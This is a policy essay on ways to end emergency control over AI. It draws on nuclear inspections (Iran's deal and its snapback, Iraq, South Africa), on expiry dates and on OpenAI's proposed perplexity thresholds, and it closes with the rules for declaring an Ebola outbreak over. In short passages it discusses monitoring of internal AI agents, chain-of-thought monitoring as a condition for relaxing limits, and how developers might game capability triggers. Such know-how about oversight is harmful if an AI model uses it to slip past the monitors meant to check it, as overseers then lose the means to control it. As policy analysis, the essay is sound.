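A checklist of specific requirements lets emergency control end in steps, without anyone having to declare that the danger as a whole has passed. The drafters write down what the restricted party must do, inspectors certify each step after seeing it done, and each certificate brings a stated amount of relief.

People who disagree about how dangerous a machine is can still agree on whether it has been removed from a building. The restricted party knows what it has to do and what it will get in return, which gives it a reason to begin. Once it receives the first relief, it also has something to lose by cheating. A government that wanted to keep its powers just after inspectors had reported the other side's compliance would have to break an explicit promise, which is harder to defend than saying that officials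 are still studying the evidence.

Most of the experience with this method comes from nuclear weapons.

### What nuclear inspectors can certify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors then audit its records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras where it is stored. If the figures match, the IAEA concludes that the declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

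These inspections reveal little about material that a country has hidden. Iraq passed them before the Gulf War of 1991 while running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the additional protocol. Under this further agreement, a state reports more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and opens more places to inspectors at short notice.

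When a country has both agreements in force, the IAEA can check the nuclear material the country has declared and look for signs of undeclared material. If all the declared material is accounted for and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

Reaching that conclusion takes years because inspectors have to test whether a country's whole account of its nuclear industry makes sense. They compare mining with fuel production, imports with declared projects, and satellite images and dust samples with what officials have told them. The country has to answer questions about each mismatch. Japan, which cooperated fully, waited more than four years after its additional protocol took effect in December 1999. Morocco's took effect in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for it in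 2024. By the IAEA's count, 137 countries had both agreements in force that year, but only 75 had the broader conclusion. For most of the rest, the IAEA could vouch only for the declared material.

The conclusion also depends on access. Some countries with very little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to inspect them. The IAEA acknowledges that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about those countries, although most of them face no accusations.

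### How the Iran deal worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran was enriching uranium, which can be used as fuel for power stations or, at a higher concentration, in bombs. It accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the deal's timetable as a series of named days.

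| Day | What brought it about | Date | What was due to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal | 18 October 2015 | Both sides prepare |
| Implementation Day | An IAEA report that Iran had taken the listed steps | 16 January 2016 | Earlier UN sanctions resolutions end; the EU and US lift most economic sanctions tied to the nuclear programme |
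| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day, or the broader conclusion if that came first | 18 October 2023 | The EU ends further sanctions; the US government seeks repeal of its sanctions laws |
| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old sanctions had returned | 18 October 2025 | The UN resolution ends and the Security Council closes the matter |

Implementation Day depended mostly on things inspectors could count or measure. Iran had to take thousands of uranium-enriching centrifuges out of use, cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and make its unfinished reactor at Arak unusable. It also had to arrange access for later inspections.

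The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) ended the earlier sanctions resolutions "upon receipt" of the IAEA's report confirming that Iran had done the required work. This took no further vote, so no Council member could hold up the relief by raising a new objection.

At first, both sides took steps they could reverse. The EU suspended some of its measures without repealing them, and the United States stopped applying some sanctions but left them in law. Iran began following the additional protocol without ratifying it. On Transition Day the EU would repeal what it had suspended, the US government would seek repeal in Congress, and Iran would seek ratification in its parliament. An AI agreement could likewise start with relief that is easy to withdraw and leave the rest until the parties have some experience of each other.

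### Why the negotiators paired dates with certificates

Either the IAEA's broader conclusion or the eight-year date could trigger Transition Day, probably because each side distrusted a different part of the process. If relief had depended only on the broader conclusion, Iran could have cooperated for decades while the IAEA kept asking questions. With only the date, Iran would have had less reason to help inspectors finish early. Having both meant that cooperation could bring relief sooner, and delay by the inspectors could postpone it only until 2023.

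The dates were also a rough estimate of how long trust would take. In the preface to the deal, the other governments said they expected it to let them "progressively" gain confidence in Iran's programme. But the drafters joined the two conditions with "or", so Iran could reach Transition Day when the date arrived, even if it had never satisfied the inspectors. Joining them with "and" would have protected the other governments against that, but Iran would again have had to wait on the IAEA.

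Termination Day would come after ten years and did not require a certificate. The Security Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme even if the IAEA had never drawn the broader conclusion. Critics of the deal regarded these expiry dates as its worst flaw. Some commitments would have lasted longer, and the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* gives January 2031 as the end of the fifteen-year ones.

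### The snapback

Restoring UN sanctions would normally have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators avoided this by letting the sanctions return automatically. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that it believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it did not, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

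Under this mechanism, known as the snapback, sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but not the return of sanctions. The accusing state did not have to prove its case to a court or to the IAEA. The Council said it would consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board, but neither could stop the process. Only the accusing state could do that without a vote, by telling the Council within the 30 days that the parties had resolved the issue.

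The snapback arrangement gave the Western powers enough security to lift sanctions. But Iran said in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments, so using the snapback could end the limits it was meant to enforce.

### How the deal came apart

The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but this did not stop President Trump from withdrawing the United States from the deal in May 2018. He could reimpose American sanctions without the snapback because they were matters of American law. The sanctions also reached foreign companies that did business with Iran and cut the country off from the international financial system, which made the deal's economic promises worthless, according to the encyclopedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

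Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the additional protocol (IAEA, 2025). Transition Day could then no longer come early, because the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion without the protocol. When Transition Day came in October 2023, UN restrictions on Iran's missiles lapsed on schedule, but the EU kept the sanctions it had promised to lift, saying that Iran had broken the deal.

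By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's director general said he could not give an assurance that its nuclear programme was peaceful until Iran helped resolve outstanding questions. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to use it would expire 51 days later, on Termination Day. China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months instead, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Termination Day was supposed to guarantee Iran an end to the matter, but it gave Iran's opponents a reason to act before it arrived.

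On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. The United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK* shows four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a second attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin, with Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

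### One resolution, two legal positions

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never came back. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, they call the European move legally and procedurally flawed. In a matching letter to the IAEA, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, they argue that the Europeans had no standing to accuse anyone because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In their view, all the UN provisions expired on 18 October 2025.

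Standing had been disputed before, in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members rejected the American claim, and the Council's president declined to act on it because members disagreed. Iran's UN mission overstates this when it says the Council confirmed that the Americans lacked standing. The Europeans had a better case in 2025, since they had never withdrawn. But nobody had settled whether a party that stayed in the deal could lose the right to trigger the snapback by failing to deliver what it had promised.

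Both camps rely on Resolution 2231, under which Termination Day does not occur if the old sanctions have returned. If the snapback was valid, the resolution did not end as scheduled. Otherwise, its provisions ended three weeks after the disputed snapback. The resolution designates no one to decide whether a snapback is valid, so each government has decided for itself.

The disagreement continued throughout 2026. According to a UN transcript of a Council debate, France said the old resolutions were legally back in force, while China said the Council had finished with the issue. A committee and a panel of experts are supposed to monitor violations of the sanctions. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 of the 15 members, to renew the panel. The panel had existed only on paper because the Council never approved its members, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia,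 China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) explains that the committee had no chair and could not work. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not protect the bodies meant to enforce them.

The snapback did not bring back the inspectors either. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November 2026 that the IAEA had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also worried about an enrichment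 plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it visit.

Iran told the IAEA in February that attacks and threats had made normal inspections legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), it still cannot rule out that some of the material has gone to other uses. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, whose members cannot agree on whether the council is still dealing with the matter.

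The Iran deal worked for a while. Iran dismantled equipment that it would probably have kept otherwise, inspectors confirmed this, and the promised relief from UN sanctions followed. The deal began to fail when one party withdrew while the other was still complying, and more careful drafting of the milestones would not have prevented that.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's experience shows what happens when inspectors' reports do not lead to any restrictions being lifted. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. A trade embargo stayed in force in the meantime.

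The resolution did contain a termination criterion for part of the embargo. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. That agreement required a Council decision, which the United States could veto. The test for lifting the ban on most imports into Iraq was even looser. The Council would review that ban every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything.

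American officials soon said that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. The United States, which held a veto, was applying a condition about who ruled Iraq in addition to the written condition about weapons.

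No one could expect Saddam to satisfy that condition, so it gave him less reason to cooperate. Full disclosure would have exposed his military secrets and, he feared, made Iraq look weak to Iran. If the embargo was going to continue anyway, he would get little in return. He had more to gain from dividing the Council, where France and Russia were more willing to ease the sanctions, and from waiting for other countries to tire of enforcing them.

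American policy does not explain everything Iraq did. Iraq's first declarations, made in April 1991 before Bush's statement, were already false. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, and it could not produce full records afterwards. It was then trying to prove that it no longer had weapons it had lied about, and no inspection can completely prove an absence. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, which were relatively easy to trace because they had serial numbers. Chemical and biological agents were much harder to trace, because Iraq had made them itself and nobody had a reliable figure for the original quantity.

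The embargo's all-or-nothing design made this worse. By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce significant amounts of material for a nuclear weapon, but Iraq got no separate relief from the embargo for this progress. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM that October, and the inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes. The next month, the press reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's leaders, which damaged UNSCOM further.

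The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq and removed Saddam. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Judged only by whether the weapons still existed, the embargo was largely a false continuation for more than a decade. Outsiders could not have known this with confidence, partly because Iraq lied and partly because it had little incentive to stop lying.

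### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa managed to prove that it had disarmed, which Iraq could not do. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not tell the public about them until March 1993.

As in Iraq, nobody from outside had watched the weapons being taken apart, and South Africa had destroyed many of the design documents. But it still had the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, which inspectors could weigh, and the operating records of the plant that had made it. Inspectors used the records to estimate how much uranium the plant could have produced and compared that with what was in storage. South Africa let them visit former weapons sites and interview people who had worked on the programme. It also disabled its unused test shafts in the Kalahari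 Desert under IAEA supervision. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest that South Africa was holding anything back.

De Klerk wanted inspectors to believe him because he was trying to end South Africa's isolation and no longer saw a use for the bombs. No agreement promised the country a particular reward for each certificate. The case therefore supports the first half of the milestone method, that inspectors can verify a dismantled programme after the fact, but offers little evidence on whether the second half, exchanging certificates for relief, works.

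### What inspectors could certify for AI

Certified milestones would suit Finke's imagined AI treaty, whose cap on training compute would rise in steps. The first rise might follow a report that inspectors had counted the chips in every large data centre. The second might require each developer to store its models' weights at a stated level of security, and the third might require monitoring to cover 99 per cent of the traffic from a company's internal agents. METR and Redwood Research estimated a similar figure when they examined OpenAI's monitoring, so measuring this coverage is realistic.

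Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies, though monitoring them has its own difficulties. Model weights are more like Iraq's chemical weapons, because a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and still be unable to show that no copy exists elsewhere.

The parties would learn less from even an accurate count than they did in Iran. Physicists can calculate roughly how long a given number of centrifuges and stock of uranium would take to yield enough material for a bomb, and the negotiators set Iran's limits to keep that time at about a year. Nobody can make the same calculation for chips and dangerous AI, and any estimate would go out of date as algorithms improved. The counted milestones would show that controls were in place, but somebody would still have to judge whether the models were safe enough for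 those controls to be lifted. The IAEA also has to make such a judgement, and it takes years to reach its broader conclusion even though nuclear technology changes far more slowly than AI.

Milestones therefore work better as conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits than as a termination criterion. A treaty could loosen its limits several times based on inspectors' reports and leave the final step to a body with wider discretion. Finke warns that the tools for checking whether states are obeying the limits might not overlap much with those for checking whether the conditions for relaxing them have been met. Counting chips would help with the first task, but the second might require access to the models and the people who test them.

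### Binding the relief, and taking it back

The terms for Iraq and Iran differed largely in what had to happen after the inspectors reported. In Iraq's case the Council still had to agree, so a government could change the conditions at the last moment. In Iran's case sanctions relief began when the report arrived. An AI law could say that the cap rises on the day the inspectors file their certificate, unless a court finds fraud. The controlling body would then have to raise its objections while the drafters were writing the milestones. Inspectors would also come under more pressure, because everyone with an interest in the result would know that the certificate decided it.

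A binding certificate makes people more anxious about mistakes, so they will want a way to reverse it. An incomplete reversal clause can cause a lot of trouble, as it did in the Iran deal. The drafters specified the accusation, the deadline and the default in detail, but left open whether a state that had broken its own promises could still accuse others, and who would decide that if the parties disagreed. The same argument would arise under an AI treaty, probably between the United States and China, and at a time when neither trusted the other. It would be much easier to settle beforehand who may accuse, which court or panel rules on a disputed accusation, and which rules apply until it does.

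The snapback restored legal texts, but inspectors still could not see the uranium. Similarly, reimposing a cap on AI training would stop new training runs but would not remove whatever developers had built while the cap was higher.

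## The case for automatic triggers

Certified milestones depend on inspectors, who can be slow or disagree with each other. A government can also shut them out, as Iran did. An automatic trigger changes the law when a date arrives or a measurement crosses a set value, without anyone having to sign off and whether or not anyone in power agrees.

Once a law sets the date an AI emergency ends, nobody can influence that date by lobbying. Companies and officials can fight over it while legislators are drafting the law, but they don't yet know who will be in government or which company will be ahead when the date arrives. Judges can also enforce a date without help from experts, because they only have to check whether it has passed.

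The larger advantage of an automatic trigger is that control lapses unless its supporters find the votes to continue it and explain why it is still needed. Legislatures are slow and often deadlocked, so when control continues by default, its opponents must assemble a majority to end it, and every deadlock favours the controlling body. Placing the burden on those who want control to continue seems fair, since the controlling body has the staff, the secret evidence and the models, and so can make its case more easily than anyone else.

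All this protects against false continuation, but a date does not protect against a false ending, because it will arrive however dangerous AI has become. To address this weakness, some recent proposals let a legislature renew the control, some use a measurement instead of a date, and some let an agency extend a waiting period.

### A date, unless the legislature renews

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a plan for AI emergencies in October 2026. The plan is mostly about American state governors, whose emergency powers often come from laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Many of these laws let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

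Under the plan, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on the basis of objective, verifiable findings, which might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. The declaration would lapse within a short period, "such as 14 days", unless the legislature ratified it. Even if ratified, it would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.

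The precedents come from the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute thinks these reforms came too late, after governors had used their emergency powers and the debate had become partisan.

Emergencies require speed, but a governor could still act within hours, as the think tank points out, because the legislature's vote matters only after two weeks. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so a similar rule for federal export controls would have forced Congress to vote on the order or let it lapse.

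The plan works only because someone other than the governor has to agree to a renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency alone, and the one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis is still in force. Requiring new evidence also matters, because legislators might otherwise renew out of habit. Even so, a governor whose party has a safe majority could probably get legislators to accept weak evidence. With an expiry date, the legislature decides whether to extend the emergency, and the emergency ends if it cannot decide, but the date doesn't help legislators judge whether AI is still dangerous.

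### A number that halts development

A measured threshold is supposed to track the danger more closely than a date can. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such thresholds in a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

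To measure capability, they favour perplexity alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Better models tend to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows.

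Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The calculation takes the natural logarithm of each probability, drops the minus sign and averages the results:

(0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 + 0.92) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

This average is the log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI publishes. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is *e* raised to that power. Here it is about 2.2, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely options.

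GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity falls only from about 2.7 to 2.0 between GPT-3.5 and that range. A limit on the test score would therefore have to be accurate to a few hundredths.

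Unlike the caps on computing power in the Sanders bill and Finke's treaty, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it applies to a model's performance regardless of how the developer achieved it. Perplexity has also stayed informative for years, while models have mastered one specialised test after another.

But the number would only determine when developers have to stop. Altman and Brockman think the separate condition for continuing past the first limit should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Somebody would have to rule on whether the successor was good enough, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. So the halt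 would begin automatically, but an adjudicator that the proposal doesn't name would decide when it ends. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer who broke the rules.

### Where perplexity misleads

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when their models are equally good. In the example above, the four logarithms add up to 3.22. If another company's equally good model splits the same text into five shorter tokens, its score is 3.22 ÷ 5, or 0.64, which is past the window that worries Pachocki. If it splits the text into three longer tokens, its score is 1.07, which is worse than GPT-3.5's.

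Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested doing so. The choice of test text would still matter. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which competitors can't normally see. Their models may also be less well trained to predict it. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had permission to use the test set.

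Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. It measures pretraining, but a model that reasons for longer before answering can solve far harder problems without predicting text any better. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

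Pachocki acknowledges this and a less obvious problem. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach the lowest possible score, the same improvement in score will correspond to a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

Perplexity could still work well as an alarm that forces developers to stop and investigate, particularly if other tests could also trigger the alarm. But it would be a poor reason to end emergency control, because high perplexity could come from a weak model or from a strong one whose abilities it doesn't measure.

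### The number that the Federal Reserve replaced

A threshold may also fail because whoever set it changes it. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero during the 2008 financial crisis. It wanted businesses to believe that borrowing would stay cheap, so in August 2011 it said it expected to keep the rate there at least until mid-2013. It then moved the date to late 2014, and later to mid-2015.

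In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with an unemployment threshold. It said it would keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, provided that inflation remained under control. Unemployment fell faster than the Federal Reserve had expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. By February 2014 it was 6.7 per cent. In March, with unemployment this close to 6.5 per cent, the Federal Reserve dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. It did not raise the rate until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 per cent.

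The Federal Reserve hadn't broken its promise. Ben Bernanke, its chairman in 2012, had stressed that 6.5 per cent unemployment was a threshold for considering a rise in interest rates, not a trigger for one. Dropping the number was also defensible, since it no longer described the job market very well. But an agency that wanted to keep its emergency powers could give the same explanation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the measure had stopped working or was about to produce a result the agency didn't want.

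A threshold binds only people who cannot change it, and AI companies have kept the right to change their own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without them. A legislature that wants a numerical threshold to bind the controlling body should write it into law and have another party do the measuring. The legislature could still change the threshold, but only by a public vote.

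### A waiting period that an agency may extend

Dario Amodei has proposed a delay that does not depend on measuring danger. In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, he asked Congress to require a waiting period after a developer trains a significantly more capable frontier model. During that period nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models, which would give people time to study it before it helped to build its successor. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", probably with narrow exceptions for safety and security work, and that an agency could lengthen it substantially.

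This limits one use of each new model, so it is much narrower than centralised control, but its default rule could still suit a broader law. When the period ends, the developer may proceed without proving that the model is safe, and an agency that wants more time has to act.

Unlike a governor under the Cato plan, the agency could apparently extend the period without anyone else's consent. If it extended every waiting period, the delay would become a ban. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk". Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) criticises him for not defining that phrase, though he does call for a well-defined administrative process. Congress could make the waiting period more predictable by fixing the length of each extension, limiting the number of extensions and requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

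Other critics think the wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models one at a time because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, the agency might know little more after even a long wait than it did at the start.

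Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is an experiment that the company may later lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models once AI begins improving itself. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and 90-day waits about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

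Outsiders also can't check the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Amodei names nobody who would verify it or record which projects used the new model. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

### Gaming the trigger

Developers may try to game any fixed rule. Under a perplexity limit, a developer could choose longer tokens, or train less on the kind of text in the test. Under a waiting period, it could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable", or use an almost finished model before its training officially ended. Inspectors might not notice. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

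Defenders of automatic triggers can reply that people also manipulate officials, and that this manipulation is harder to detect. If a company changes how it splits text shortly before a measurement, the change leaves a record, but a private conversation with a minister may not. The law could also require an independent laboratory to do the measuring, using text that developers have never seen. That would make cheating harder, but it would not make the number a better measure of danger.

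A fixed end date is almost impossible to manipulate, but people can prepare for it. Finke worries that developers would spend a fixed term getting ready to expand, and the Iran deal's final date gave its opponents a reason to act before it arrived. The possibility of renewal helps a little, because a company that buys chips in anticipation of the expiry wastes its money if the limits are renewed. But the more likely renewal is, the less credible the promise that the limits will end. Raising the limits gradually before the final date would give developers less to gain from rushing to expand on the last day.

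### When the date falls at a bad time

The most serious objection is that control might expire just after a new attack, or while the legislature is deadlocked over something unrelated to AI. Legislators can reduce this risk by voting on renewal months in advance and allowing themselves one short extension if they have not finished. Some risk will remain, because a default expiry that never took effect would put no pressure on anyone.

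How much this matters depends on what expires. If an expiry in the middle of a crisis allowed companies to publish the weights of dangerous models, a new law a week later would be too late. If it only ended the controlling body's exclusive right to develop frontier models, the legislature could restore that right before most companies had completed a large training run. An expiry date is therefore a reasonable way to end a monopoly, provided that permanent law restricts the release of dangerous models.

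## Whether evidence can show that the risk has passed

An expiry date ends emergency control whether or not AI is still dangerous. Most people would rather end it when the danger has passed, and for some dangers an adjudicator can tell when that has happened, as health authorities do with Ebola.

### Forty-two quiet days

Someone who catches Ebola normally falls ill within 21 days. WHO considers an outbreak over when a country has had no new cases for twice that long, 42 days, after the last patient's recovery or burial. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) explains that the wait allows time to detect any chain of infection that health workers have missed.

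A period without reported cases is evidence that an outbreak is over only if somebody is looking for cases. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) requires active surveillance to be "demonstrably in place", along with good laboratories. Of the 720 Ebola deaths that Congo reported in the three weeks before 18 November 2026, 452 happened outside treatment centres, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers there are evidently finding many patients too late, so a period without reported cases would be weaker evidence there than in a country that finds its cases early.

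Even with a rule this simple, officials can disagree about when to start counting. Uganda's health minister declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July 2026, 42 days after the last locally infected patient was discharged, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak After 42 Days Without* (2026). But a patient infected in Congo stayed in care until 16 July. WHO counted from that date and declared the outbreak over on 27 August, according to MyJoyOnline's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak after 42 days without a* (2026).

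In October two people who had recently passed through Uganda tested positive, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria. The first had come from Congo. Biryabarema (2026) reports in *Uganda imposes 21-day quarantine on citizens returning from Congo* that Swiss authorities believed the second, a Swiss diplomat's wife, had caught the virus in Uganda, but Uganda's government disputed this. If the Swiss are right, somebody in Uganda was infectious after both declarations, though the virus may have been newly brought in from Congo.

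### The chance of another case

Forty-two days is a rule of thumb. Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016), in *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*, objected that nobody had given a theoretical reason for doubling the incubation period. They proposed calculating the chance of another case and declaring the outbreak over once it fell below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this:

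chance of further cases ≈ 1 − ∏ [(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × F(t − τᵢ))]ᵏ, where q = R ÷ (R + k)

- *t* is today's date and *τᵢ* is the day patient *i* fell ill, so *t − τᵢ* is the number of days since then.
- *F* is the share of onward infections that should have shown symptoms by now. It comes from the serial interval, the time between one person falling ill and someone they infected falling ill.
- *R* is the average number of people each patient infects.
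- *k* measures how evenly patients spread the disease. A low *k* means that a few patients cause most of the infections.
- ∏ means working out the bracket for every patient and multiplying the results. The bracket, raised to the power *k*, is the chance that a patient will cause no further cases.

For Ebola, Hart and colleagues use an *R* of 0.95, a *k* of 0.18 and an average serial interval of 15.3 days. On the day a single patient falls ill, *F* is zero and the formula gives a 28 per cent chance of further cases. The chance falls to 21 per cent after about two weeks, when *F* reaches 0.5, and to 0.9 per cent after about 45 days, when *F* reaches 0.99. If ten patients had all fallen ill 45 days ago, the chance would be about 9 per cent, because any of them might have infected someone.

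Under WHO's rule, South Korea could have declared its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, over on 2 August. Nishiura and colleagues found that the chance of another case had fallen below 5 per cent by 21 July. Their choice of 5 per cent was arbitrary, but any level between 0.5 and 10 per cent gave a date from 21 to 24 July, so people with very different attitudes to risk could have agreed to within a few days.

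The formula is approximate because it assumes that the number of people a patient has already infected does not help predict how many more will follow, which is wrong when a few patients infect many others. Hart and colleagues developed a more exact method and applied it to two Ebola outbreaks in Congo. When the authorities declared them over, in 2017 and 2020, the remaining chance of another case was 0.12 per cent and 0.01 per cent, respectively. If officials had accepted a 1 per cent chance, they could have declared the outbreaks over 12 and 23 days earlier.

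Neither method accounts for unreported cases. Nishiura and colleagues thought this acceptable in South Korea, where health workers had traced every possible contact late in the outbreak, but they warned against using their method for the much larger Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

### Liberia's three flare-ups

Ebola can return after a country has met the 42-day rule, as it did in Liberia during that epidemic. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola on 9 May 2015, and *Enhancing Ebola Virus Disease Surveillance and Prevention in Counties Without Confirmed Cases* (Weah, Doedeh and colleagues, 2017) describes three flare-ups that followed.

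| Flare-up began | Days since Liberia was last declared free | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2015 | 51 | Sexual contact with a survivor |
| 24 November 2015 | 82 | A survivor who became infectious again during pregnancy |
| 1 April 2016 | 78 | A traveller from Guinea |

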